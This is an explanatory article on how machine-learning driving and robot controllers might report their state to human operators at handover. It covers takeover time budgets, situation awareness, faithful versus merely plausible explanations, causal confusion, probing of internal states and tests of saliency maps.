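# How machine-learning controllers report their own state to human operators at handover

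## What a handover is and what the machine would have to report

A learned controller is a system, usually a neural network, that turns sensor input into control actions by rules learned from data. Roboticists also call it a policy. In a car, the input may be camera images and the output a steering angle and a brake pressure, many times a second. In a robot arm, the output is a set of joint movements. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the controller until its outputs suit the training examples. While the controller runs, its internal state, meaning the values inside it at a given moment, determines what it does next.

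Many of these controllers still need a person for situations they cannot manage. A handover is the transfer of control from the machine to that person. Sometimes the person starts it by grabbing the wheel. Otherwise the machine issues a takeover request, a signal to take control such as a tone, an icon or a spoken phrase. SAE International, the engineering body whose vocabulary the car industry uses, calls this a "request to intervene". An early SAE summary, *Automated driving*, defines it as a notification that the driver should "promptly begin or resume" driving.

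The time budget is the time between the takeover request and the moment the machine can no longer handle the situation. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, distinguishes it from takeover time, which runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate input. Researchers usually detect that input when the driver turns the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10 per cent of the way down.

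Handover is one event in supervised autonomy, an arrangement in which the machine acts and a person watches, responds to its queries or steps in. That person might be a driver using motorway assistance or someone overseeing a dozen warehouse robots from a desk. At handover, both need to know what is happening, what the controller was doing and why it is stopping, but even a controller that drives very well may report none of this.

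### Who has to watch the road

SAE sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, and the important boundary for handover is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over at any time. At Level 3, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, the system does all the driving within a limited domain (certain roads, speeds or weather), and the person must respond when requested. The person may look away in the meantime. SAE calls this person the "fallback-ready user", who is expected to be receptive to vehicle failures as well as requests in the role table of Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*.

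People do not always keep to these roles. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) states that a driver who neglects to monitor the road still has the role of driver. Someone reading a phone in a Level 2 car is therefore just as disengaged from driving as a Level 3 user when they have to take over, and may get no request to do so. This case is more common, since almost every assisted-driving system on sale in early 2026 was Level 2, according to TimesLIVE's *Carmakers advance ‘eyes-off’ driving as safety and liability concerns grow* (2026), and several makers have been retreating from Level 3.

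### Why the returning person starts behind

The difficulty long predates machine learning. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, studied industrial process plants where automatic control handled normal running and an operator stood by for abnormal conditions. She observed that designers who think people are unreliable try to remove the operator, but leave the operator the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. When the operator has to take over, something is probably already wrong with the process, so the job demands more skill than usual from a person whose skills have faded through disuse.

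Her most useful idea for handover is what she called working storage. An operator in manual control keeps in mind the results of his earlier predictions and decisions about the process, rather than raw readings, and uses them to make the next ones. These take time to build up, so manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to act quickly on a plant that has been running itself can act only on minimum information. A driver who looks up from a tablet lacks the same kind of knowledge and has only seconds to build it up.

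Bainbridge raised two objections to having the person keep watching the machine. She cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Her second, more fundamental objection was that if engineers installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more variables, no person can check in real time that it is deciding correctly. The person can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the operator had to follow the details, she thought, the computer would have to decide by methods and at a pace the operator could follow, even if that made it less efficient. It is hard to see how a large neural network could meet that condition.

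She also warned that automatic control can hide a growing fault by correcting for it, so her rule was that "automatic systems should fail obviously". For example, a lane-keeping system that steers a little harder each minute to offset a failing tyre keeps the car straight, and the driver feels nothing wrong until the system can no longer compensate.

Later researchers called these effects the out-of-the-loop problem: people who oversee automation become less able to intervene when it fails. They explain it mainly by a loss of situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on around them. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) quotes human-factors researcher Mica Endsley's 1988 definition, which has three levels: perceiving the elements around one, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. A driver can perceive a van in the mirror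 without comprehending that it occupies the lane they want or projecting that it will be alongside in three seconds.

Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) attributes the loss of awareness to poor displays, lapses of vigilance, complacency, and the weaker mental engagement that comes with only monitoring. Endsley also repeats her "automation conundrum", which holds that the more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. This is a generalisation from some thirty years of studies, many of them in aviation, and it doesn't quantify how fast awareness falls as reliability rises. If it holds for cars, a more reliable controller would hand over less often, but drivers would be less likely to be ready when it did.

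People are also poor judges of their own awareness. Endsley cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies that found very little correlation between how aware people were and how aware they thought they were. She also cites a survey of Tesla drivers in which 46 per cent believed Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45 per cent reported more complacency. So designers cannot count on drivers to ask for the information they lack.

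### What a report could contain

Endsley (2019), in *Explainable and Transparent AI*, listed what an operator needs to understand about an automated system: what it does and does not know about the situation, what it is doing and why, what it will do next, and whether it can handle the conditions ahead or needs help. Much of this falls into three kinds of information, which differ in their source and in how anyone could check them.

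One thing the machine would have to report is the situation outside, such as a stopped lorry, a closed lane or a motorcycle in the blind spot. *Improving Take-over Situation by Active Communication* (Sester, Vollrath and Cheng, 2021) proposes that a car should point out the relevant objects at takeover, including hidden ones, describe their likely movements and suggest an action, much as a helpful co-driver would. It is a concept paper and reports no trial. This information can come from sensors and maps alone, without any access to the controller's internal state, and the driver can check most of it through the windscreen.

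The controller would also have to report its own condition, including its confidence, limits and faults. Often a separate module, called a failure detector, watches the controller and raises an alarm when it predicts failure. One possible trigger is out-of-distribution input, which is unlike the data engineers used to train the controller. The National Academies committee distinguishes four kinds of uncertainty: about the data (a dirty lens, two sensors in conflict), about what the data mean, about what will happen next, and about whether the chosen action will work. A single confidence percentage on a dashboard combines all four. The committee uses "self-awareness" for a system's ability to track its own performance and limits, says explicitly that the term does not imply consciousness, and leaves open whether such tracking can improve handovers. The alarm's accuracy, at least, can be measured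 by checking whether the controller fails when predicted.

The last thing the machine would have to report is the reason. A driver may want the reason for the handover, which is usually a fact about the outside situation or the controller's condition ("roadworks", "camera blocked"), or the reason for an action, such as why the car just braked. The reason for an action is a claim about which parts of the input and which computations produced the output, and the driver can't confirm it by looking through the windscreen. Researchers usually answer with a post-hoc explanation, an account that some method produces after training. It may be a saliency map, an image that marks the parts of the input to which the output is most sensitive. Other systems give the reason in words. A vision-language-action model, a network that takes in images and produces both text and control actions, can write a reasoning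 trace before or while it acts.

All these forms share a weakness: they can be plausible without being faithful. In research on language software, an explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader and faithful if it reflects what actually produced the action. Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) shows how the two can differ. Suppose developers add a component that writes a sentence about each decision, and train it on sentences that people wrote. It will write the kind of thing people say, but nothing in that training ties the sentence to the decision.

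Suppose a car brakes for a shadow and its voice system announces a pedestrian. The driver searches for someone who is not there, and will probably trust the next braking more than it deserves. Giving no explanation would have done less harm, which is roughly why Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful account may be the worst case. Studies cited by the National Academies committee also found that explanations can encourage over-reliance when they contain no meaningful new information. Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody can observe the decision process directly, so researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

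In a 2019 talk, Endsley distinguished explainability from transparency, partly by timing. Explanation in her sense is usually retrospective, focuses on why the system acted as it did, and is separate from the system's ordinary output. Transparency is provided in real time through the operator's display, which shows what the system is doing, how well, and what comes next. The National Academies committee adopted much the same distinction and judged that, when time is short, operators will base decisions mainly on the live display, while explanations would help by improving their understanding for later occasions. The committee also cites Miller, who disagrees about the live display. Miller argues that people in demanding military settings will be too overloaded to review a system's performance as it happens, so they have to develop their understanding in training beforehand or debriefing afterwards.

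### Seven seconds at 120 km/h

For example, a car is travelling at 120 km/h, or 33.3 metres a second, when its system issues a takeover request 7 seconds before it would reach a crashed vehicle in its lane. The car will cover about 233 metres in that time. The speed is realistic because the United Nations regulation on Level 3 lane keeping now extends to 130 km/h, according to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), though each country has to adopt the change before anyone may use it there.

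In *Take over!*, a simulator experiment at BMW, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) told 32 company employees that the automation was flawless and needed no monitoring, and gave them a visual search task. After 14 minutes on average, a tone and an icon signalled them to take over, just as the vehicle in front swerved away and revealed an accident. Half the participants had 5 seconds and half had 7. In the 7-second group, drivers first braked after 3.10 seconds on average and first steered after 3.65. Only a minority looked over their shoulder to check the blind spot. Their accelerations during the manoeuvre averaged 5.67 m/s², against 1.78 for people who had been driving by hand and met the same accident. The groups in that comparison were small (13 and 8 people), but the result fits Bainbridge's account well, because the drivers took back the controls before they understood the situation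 on the road.

Now replace the tone with speech. Assume a synthetic voice at 2.5 words a second, an ordinary talking pace. Seven seconds hold 17 words at most, and only 7 of them come before the average driver brakes. These are possible messages for the three contents:

| Content | Message | Words | Speaking time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation outside | "Crash ahead, your lane. Middle lane clear." | 7 | 2.8 s | 93 m |
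| Controller's condition | "Lane control ending. Still holding speed." | 6 | 2.4 s | 80 m |
| Reason | "Control is ending because the vehicle ahead swerved and the object behind it resembled nothing in the training data." | 19 | 7.6 s | 253 m |

The message about the outside situation barely fits in the time available, and so does the message about the controller's condition if it is given alone. Together they take 5.2 seconds and end when the car is 60 metres from the wreck, long after most drivers have had to commit to an action. The message giving the reason does not fit, because the car reaches the wreck before the sentence ends. Shortening it to "unknown object ahead" would turn it into a report on the outside situation, with a hint about the controller's condition.

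The driver also doesn't have time to listen to a whole message before braking. Stopping from 120 km/h in the 130 metres that remain after 3.10 seconds takes a steady deceleration of about 4.3 m/s². If braking starts at 5 seconds, the required deceleration is 8.3 m/s², close to what ordinary tyres can deliver on a dry road.

A picture is not limited by speaking rate, but it takes visual attention that the driver needs for the road. A longer time budget helps less than one might expect. Liang and colleagues list recommended budgets of 5 to 15 seconds, and note findings that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. In one experiment they list, drivers who had 15 seconds still made their first input after about 3 seconds. Mean takeover times in the studies they reviewed range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and some people in any group need far longer than the mean.

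Bainbridge sorted failures by speed. If a process can safely wait several minutes, a person can work out what is happening. If there is somewhat less time, heavily practised responses may gain a little more. For failures within a few seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. Seven seconds on a motorway is uncomfortably close to the fast end of this range. A driver with that long can use a fact about the road and perhaps one about the car, and it would be better if the display showed the fact about the car before the handover request.

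An explanation of why a machine acted is useful when nobody has to respond immediately, such as when an engineer reviews a drive afterward or a supervisor oversees a machine that can simply stop. When a warehouse robot halts in an aisle, some throughput is lost, but the supervisor has time to read all 19 words of the explanation and ask for more.

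## Why training gives a controller no account of itself: the theoretical arguments

Even a supervisor with plenty of time can read a report only if the controller can produce one, and the usual ways of training a controller do nothing to give it that ability. To see why, we can treat the controller as a chain that takes an observation *o* (camera images, speed, the planned route), computes an internal state *h* from *o*, and computes an action *a* from *h*.

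### What the training score covers

Many driving and robot controllers learn by imitation. Engineers record an expert at work and adjust the network until its output matches the expert's. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) writes out the objective for a car whose action consists of three numbers: brake and throttle between 0 and 1, and steering between −1 and 1. In simplified notation, training minimises the average, over all the recordings, of

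error(expert's action, controller's action) + error(expert's path, controller's path).

Robot builders train vision-language-action models in much the same way. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026) describes an objective that matches a predicted sequence of actions to the expert's. Reinforcement learning replaces the expert with a reward, such as points for progress and penalties for collisions. An action affects that reward only through its effect on the world.

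None of these scores includes the internal state *h*, so two controllers that produce the same action for every observation score the same. An easy way to construct such a pair is to take a trained network, multiply *h* by an invertible matrix, and have the next layer undo the multiplication. The actions stay the same, but the numbers in *h* now represent different things. If one of them used to track the distance to the car in front, probably none does now. The network's architecture and the training algorithm favour some arrangements of *h* over others, but not because people can read them.

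Suppose the controller has an extra output that prints a sentence about itself. The score doesn't depend on this output, so a false sentence doesn't lower it. Engineers could score the sentence too, but they would need correct answers to compare it with. They can get correct answers to "is the lens blocked?", but nobody has them for "why did the car brake?", only human-written sentences like those in Jacovi and Goldberg's example. The argument is therefore much stronger against reports of reasons than against reports of the controller's condition.

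The argument also covers only what training rewards, so readable structure could still appear as a by-product. Researchers do not seem to count on this, though. *Interpretable Decision-Making* adds terms to the objective to make its network easier to interpret, and Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, looks for reliability in monitors and planners built around the learned controller.

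### An object list or a single network

Older driving systems divide the job into modules. One module turns sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds, another predicts where they will go, and a planner chooses a manoeuvre by rules that engineers wrote, often with named modes such as "follow" or "stop". Software can copy a report directly from such a system. If the mode is "stop" and the rule fired on object 14, a lorry 60 metres ahead, then "stopping for a lorry" is the planner's real reason. If the system has mistaken a bridge for a lorry, the report still gives the planner's real reason, and the driver can learn from it what the machine got wrong about the road.

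An end-to-end system trains one network, or a short stack of them, to go from images to a path or a control action. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan et al., 2025) describes one that comma.ai put into openpilot, its open-source Level 2 driving assistant. The network steers, while a conventional cruise control handles speed. The network's first stage also outputs lane lines and road edges, but these are for visualisation and "never used as part of a steering policy".

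In this design, the car does not steer by the lane lines it displays, though a driver who sees crisp lines would naturally assume it does. The lines and the steering are computed from the same image features, so mud on the camera would probably spoil both, but a fault after that shared stage could ruin the steering and leave the lines looking perfect.

Goff and colleagues accept this because hand-written rules take a lot of engineering to extend to unusual situations, whereas they expect an end-to-end system to improve with more data and computing power. In a trial of about two months with 500 users, their newer version was engaged for 52 per cent of the distance driven, compared with 48 per cent for their other end-to-end version. They did not test a modular system alongside these, so the trial doesn't show whether a modular or an end-to-end design drives better.

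### Causal confusion

A good match with the recordings is also little evidence of what the controller responds to. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration. Engineers train a network to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever someone applies the brake. The network learns to brake when the light is on. A second network, trained on the same images with the dashboard masked, learns to brake for pedestrians.

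Training would not catch this. Suppose the expert brakes for 3 seconds and the camera records 10 frames a second. A controller that copies the light agrees with the expert on 29 of those 30 frames. It misses only the first, when the expert has decided to brake but the light is still off. On the road, missing that frame means the controller never brakes, because the light comes on only after braking starts.

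Some parts of an observation cause the expert's action, while others only correlate with it because both depend on what happened a moment earlier. That correlation holds in recordings, including those engineers hold back for testing, but breaks once the controller's own actions determine what the camera captures. De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in standard control tasks by adding the previous action to the observation. In the video game Pong, they printed it on the screen as a small number. Pong controllers with this number predicted the expert's actions better on held-out data but played worse.

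They also reprint results from an earlier driving study set in a video game. Controllers that received the car's recent positions fitted the held-out recordings better than controllers that did not, but they drove about half as far and averaged 6.49 collisions against 3.38. Results varied widely between runs, and the collision figures overlap. Goff and colleagues saw a similar reversal, in which the version trained purely on recordings had the lowest error on recorded drives but passed only 5 of 24 simulated lane-centring tests, while the versions trained in simulation passed all 24. They attribute this to small errors accumulating, not to confusion about causes. Either way, low error on recordings is weak evidence that a controller works the way its designers think it does.

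Newer controllers have related faults. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained controllers on recorded traffic from the robotaxi company Waymo, then deleted other vehicles at random from 10,000 test scenes. The controllers left the road more often when they were alone on it, even though an empty road should be easier. They were apparently using the other cars as a cue for where to drive. More training data reduced the problem but did not remove it.

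If a controller has learned to brake in response to the dashboard light, a faithful report to its driver would be "braking because the dashboard light is on", which would be useful to an engineer but baffling to anyone else. A language module trained on the same recordings would report "braking for a pedestrian", because a pedestrian is usually present when the expert brakes. Finding the real cause takes an experiment. De Haan and colleagues trained a single network to act under every possible choice of which inputs count as causes, then found the right choice by letting the candidates act or by asking the expert about situations where they disagreed.

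### What the internal state has thrown away

Sometimes the fact a driver needs is not in the controller at all. Let *S* be some fact about the road, and let *r* be a report that a module computes from *h* alone. Information then flows in one direction, from *S* to *o* to *h* to *r*. Mutual information, written *I*, measures how many bits one quantity reveals about another on average. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, holds that no step in such a chain can add any:

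*I*(*S*; *r*) ≤ *I*(*S*; *h*) ≤ *I*(*S*; *o*).

Suppose that half of 1,000 test scenes have a stalled car in the lane far ahead. The camera shows the car clearly, so the image carries the full 1 bit needed to tell the two kinds of scene apart. Suppose also that distant stationary objects never affected what the expert did next in the training data, and that the network learned to treat them all as background. If *h* has the same distribution with or without the stalled car, it carries 0 bits about the car. A report computed from *h* then can't indicate whether the car is there any better than chance, whether the report comes from a warning lamp or the largest language model.

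Partial loss is probably more typical. Say that all *h* retains is one on-off feature for "something large and grey ahead", which also responds to bridges and road signs:

| Scene | Feature on | Feature off |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled car in lane | 450 | 50 |
| Lane clear | 150 | 350 |

The best possible report announces a stalled car whenever the feature is on. It is right in 450 + 350 = 800 scenes of 1,000, and *h* carries about 0.30 bits of the original 1. Stalled cars are much rarer on a real road. If one scene in 1,000 contains one, the feature comes on for about 0.9 stalled cars and 300 clear lanes in every 1,000 scenes, so more than 99 per cent of the announcements are false, however the message is worded.

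Networks discard information because doing so improves their performance. Goff and colleagues deliberately limit the image features to about 700 bits by adding noise during training, which stops the controller from exploiting flaws in the simulated images. An uncompressed colour image of 128 by 256 pixels, the size their simulator uses, takes up 786,432 bits. Most of those are redundant, and 700 bits leave ample room for one bit about a stalled car, but training favours information that improves the steering.

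A reporting module can avoid this limit by using the camera image directly. It may then report the stalled car correctly, but it is describing the road, so its message will be the same whether or not the controller has registered the car. The most valuable message for a driver might be "stalled car ahead, and the steering is not responding to it", which requires access to both *o* and *h*.

### Whether competence requires a model of the world

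There is a serious argument on the other side: a machine that does many things well may have to carry a model of its surroundings, in which case *h* would hold plenty to report. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a version of this. Their agent accepts goals made of up to *n* steps in sequence and succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. Given only its choices, an experimenter can work out the probability *P* that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

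√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method is to offer the agent two incompatible goals and see from its first move which one it treats as more achievable. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and, like cars, see only part of their surroundings.

The bound is less reassuring for rare events. With *n* = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 for an event with a probability of 0.5. For an event with a probability of 0.001, such as a stalled car in the fast lane, it is at most 0.0067. That is nearly seven times the probability itself, so the agent could behave as if the event never happened and still meet the standard. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents need not learn such transitions. They also prove that nothing can be recovered from an agent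 that is competent only at goals one step ahead.

The theorem does not strictly apply to a lane-keeping network, which doesn't accept arbitrary sequences of goals. More general robots come closer to meeting this condition, but even for them, the theorem gives an outside experimenter a way to extract a model by posing a long series of artificial goals. It does not give the agent a way to state that model, and a model of how traffic moves would not record why the car just braked.

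### Reading facts out of the network

Researchers look for such content with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a fact from *h* while the controller stays fixed. They run the controller on scenes where they already know the fact, store *h* for each, train the probe on some scenes and test it on the rest. If the probe beats chance on the test scenes, *h* carries information about the fact. If it doesn't, *h* may lack the information, or the probe may be too simple to find it.

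In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of work on language networks, Belinkov (2021) warns that high accuracy may reflect the probe more than the network. Probes do fairly well even on networks with random weights, because *h* retains some of the input whatever the weights are. One safeguard is to train the same probe on random labels, which it can only memorise, and report the difference between its accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones.

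His more fundamental objection is that researchers train the probe and the network separately, so nothing in the procedure shows that the network uses what the probe finds. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests this directly by erasing the fact from *h* and checking whether the network's behaviour changes. It finds that, in language networks, high probe accuracy does not imply that the network uses the fact. Erasure has its own difficulties. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) finds that the original erasure method did less damage than random deletions in two of three cases, and recommends more precise erasure methods.

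The clearest case in robotics comes from *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026). Jiang, Cao and colleagues took four robot controllers that follow written instructions and changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene. In 86.5 to 98.3 per cent of simulated attempts, the robot still went for the object it had learned to pick up in that scene. Two of the controllers were also tested on real robots, which did the same in 81 and 94 per cent of attempts. Yet probes could read the newly named object from those two controllers' internal states with near-perfect accuracy.

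In one example, the instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but the arm still picked up the tomato sauce. A status display driven by the probe would have shown "target: BBQ sauce" throughout. The controllers did respond to language, since replacing the whole instruction with a random sentence lowered their success rates. Jiang and colleagues found that instruction words contributed relatively little to computing the action, and that training on the robot tasks had reorganised *h* around the scene. They do not claim that either finding is the cause.

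The evidence from driving networks is more mixed. Jeon and colleagues used probes to read out where a controller predicted a neighbouring vehicle would be up to 4 seconds later. They then altered that prediction inside the network, for instance by moving the neighbour into the car's path, and used a second probe to read out the car's own plan. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for an imitation-trained controller, 37 of 58 for one trained by reward, and 40 of 64 for a traffic-prediction network. These networks therefore use the information at least some of the time, although the study measured a decoded plan, not the movement of a car.

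In simulated collisions, the area around the car stood out clearly in the imitation-trained controller's internal state only in the last 10 steps, or 1 second, before impact. The reward-trained controller showed a similar pattern, though this result is based on far fewer collisions. Even a perfect readout of either network would have given a driver about 1 second of warning, compared with the 5 or 7 seconds in the BMW experiment.

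Other researchers search *h* without deciding in advance what to look for. They train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and then check what each feature responds to. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, used this method on a simple single-camera driving network. Clusters of the features matched the intended route with 98.3 per cent accuracy, and some features responded when the researchers edited a traffic light or a stop sign in the image. This links the features to the scene, but linking them to the network's actions takes a further experiment. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) looks for features that match speed, acceleration and the driving command. Its networks receive all three as inputs, so finding them mostly checks that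 the method works.

Information read from a controller's internal states may also be redundant. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that the internal states of two driving networks predicted their failures, but less well than simpler monitors that used only the networks' outputs and, for one network, the car's own motion. Adding the internal states to those monitors did not measurably improve them.

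### Controllers simple enough to read

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that if an explanation agreed perfectly with a model, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. A separate explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the user can't tell where. Rudin recommends building models that people can read in the first place.

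Rudin rejects the usual objection that readable models perform worse, calling it a myth. Her argument mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. A model with three rules, based on age and past crimes, predicted reoffending as accurately as a commercial tool that needs more than 130 factors. Both examples use tabular data, whereas a driving controller starts from pixels. For images, Rudin claims only that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

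Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, tested the trade-off on control tasks. They trained small controllers (linear formulas, decision trees and tiny networks) to imitate large expert networks, and then ran the small ones in their place. One of their programs drives MountainCar, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. With position *x* and velocity *v*, it computes three scores and takes the action with the highest:

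- push left: 0.969*x* − 30.830*v* + 0.575
- do nothing: −0.205*x* + 22.592*v* − 0.630
- push right: −0.763*x* + 8.237*v* + 0.054

At *x* = −0.5, when the car is rolling right at *v* = 0.02, the scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the program pushes it right. When the car is rolling left at the same speed, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so the program pushes it left. Anyone can check with a calculator that the program pushes the car the way it is already rolling, and this arithmetic is a faithful account of the program's choice because it is the computation that produces the choice.

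Results on harder tasks varied. In LunarLander, a simulated moon landing, controllers could be simplified up to a point without performing worse, and a small network gave the best compromise. In Pong, decision trees did best, and only fairly simple controllers solved the game. In Seaquest, a submarine game, none of the small controllers reached the required score. The best predictor of how simple a good controller could be was the number of values describing the situation. Pong has 20 and Seaquest has 180. Kohler and colleagues measured simplicity by running time and program size, so they did not test whether a person would understand the controllers.

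Rudin is right that the trade-off does not always hold, since simplicity sometimes helped. But the Atari controllers received lists of objects and positions instead of raw images, so other software had already identified the objects, and the method still failed at 180 input values. A colour image of 128 by 256 pixels has 98,304. For a car, the realistic version of Rudin's proposal is a readable planner on top of a learned vision network, which is the modular design again. The planner's reasons would be faithful from the object list onwards, but it would be as hard as before to explain how the vision network came to put a lorry on that list.

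## Intervention tests of saliency maps and simplified copies

A readable planner covers only the part of the system after the object list. For the rest, researchers usually leave the network unchanged and add a post-hoc explanation, such as a saliency map or a simpler copy of the controller. Either can look convincing when it is wrong, so to test one, a researcher has to change the scene, the network or a value inside the network, and see whether the behaviour and the explanation change as they should.

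### Computing a saliency map

Atrey, Clary and Jensen tested three kinds of saliency map on networks that play video games (*Exploratory Not Explanatory*, 2019). Let *I* be the image and *f*ₐ(*I*) the score the network gives action *a* before choosing an action.

A gradient map, which Atrey and colleagues call a Jacobian map, uses the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel (*i*, *j*):

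*G*(*i*, *j*) = | ∂*f*ₐ / ∂*I*(*i*, *j*) |

The computer gets every derivative in one backward pass through the network, the same operation used in training. A pixel is bright if changing it slightly would change the score a lot.

A perturbation map uses a larger change. Software blurs a small patch around (*i*, *j*) to make a new image *I*′, runs the network again and adds up the squared changes over all actions:

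*P*(*i*, *j*) = ½ Σₐ ( *f*ₐ(*I*) − *f*ₐ(*I*′) )²

It then moves the patch and repeats until it has covered the image.

An object map works on whole objects. The software finds each one by comparing the image with stored templates, paints over object *k* in the background colour, and takes the difference:

*O*(*k*) = *f*ₐ(*I*) − *f*ₐ(*I* without *k*)

Here the score is usually the future reward the network predicts for the action, so a positive result means the object raised that prediction.

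These methods can disagree about the same image. Suppose a car's braking score is min(1, 5*x*), where *x* is the brightness of the brake light ahead, from 0 to 1. With the light on at *x* = 0.8, the score is capped at 1, so a tiny change in *x* does not affect it. The gradient is therefore zero, and the gradient map shows the light as dark, although it is the only thing making the car brake. Blurring the light to *x* = 0.1 lowers the score to 0.5, which gives a perturbation saliency of ½ × 0.5² = 0.125, so the perturbation map shows the light as bright. Both calculations are correct, but a driver shown only the gradient map would rule out the true cause.

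Atrey and colleagues point out that blurring or painting over pixels produces images the game could never draw, and the network's output on them may not mean much. A person also has to infer "the car braked for the lorry" from "the output is sensitive to these pixels". *Driving the Wrong Way* adds that a map shows where a network is sensitive but not what the network represents there, and that it tends to highlight only the most prominent of several factors.

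### Moving the bricks

In 11 of the 90 papers they reviewed, Atrey and colleagues found a total of 46 claims that used saliency maps as evidence about a game-playing network. In all 46, the researchers took the bright areas to be the network's focus of attention, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. Only 3 of the claims had further evidence. One was supported by more saliency samples from other runs, and the other two by experiments that changed the game. In Ms Pacman, for instance, researchers who suspected memorisation put an extra pellet beside a path the network had followed in training, and the network did not eat it.

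Many of the remaining claims would be hard to test. For example, when a saliency map for a racing game shifted from the other cars to the mileage counter near the end of a stage, the researchers wrote that the agent "celebrates in advance".

Atrey and colleagues proposed that anyone making a claim from a saliency map should state which objects are salient, what learned representation they infer from this, and what behaviour that representation produces. They tested three claims with Toybox, a rebuilt set of Atari games in which an experimenter can set the position of every object. Because Toybox redraws the screen from the new positions, the altered image is still one the game could produce.

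Their best-known case is Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Trained networks often open a tunnel through the wall, and because the tunnel then appears bright on the saliency map, people concluded that the network aims at tunnels. If it does, the bright patch should move with the tunnel when the wall is shifted sideways. When the researchers shifted the wall to the left, the tunnel became less salient, and when they shifted it to the right, it became more salient. Because the paddle was on the right, they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern still did not reappear. The brightness depended on the tunnel's position on the screen, so the map is not evidence that the network aims at tunnels. The network might still aim at them, because the experiment measured the maps and not where the ball went.

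The next case was Amidar, a maze game with enemies, where the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. One explanation was that the network used the score to guide its route. The researchers reset the displayed score to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. Play got worse to different degrees, usually because the player died early, so the score did matter, consistent with its salience on the maps. But the salience of the score stayed close to normal throughout. Across the three kinds of map, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from −0.10 to 0.29.

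This is the most worrying of the three cases for anyone who wants to put a saliency map on a dashboard, because the map would have looked much the same whether the network was playing well or going to die early in the game.

The last claim was that enemies become more salient as they approach, because the network has learned to avoid them. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the correlations between distance and saliency in object maps ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies, with no consistent direction. Perturbation maps fit the claim weakly, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers intervened to move the enemies, the perturbation correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13. A person who saw a pattern in the maps might therefore have seen a real correlation, but distance was apparently not causing the changes in saliency.

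These findings come from one training method and two games, and Atrey and colleagues call their choice of network arbitrary. There is no comparable road experiment. Still, a saliency map of a wet junction at dusk is unlikely to be easier to interpret, since the games are deterministic and visually simple, and the researchers knew where every object was.

### Scrambling the network

Another kind of test changes the network instead of the image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took trained image classifiers and replaced their learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input. By the end, none of the learned weights remain. If the saliency map still looks the same, it can't have shown what the network had learned.

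Scrambling the network changed the gradient maps and the maps from Grad-CAM, a popular method that works from a network's later layers. Guided Backpropagation, which alters the backward pass to get cleaner pictures, gave nearly the same map for the scrambled network as for the trained one. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes an intermediate case. When a method multiplies the gradient by a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline remains visible however much of the network is random, because the outline comes from the photograph.

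Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly assigned labels, so there was no real pattern to learn. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully passed both checks. For most of the methods, the map of a handwritten zero looked about as sensible when the network could do no better than chance.

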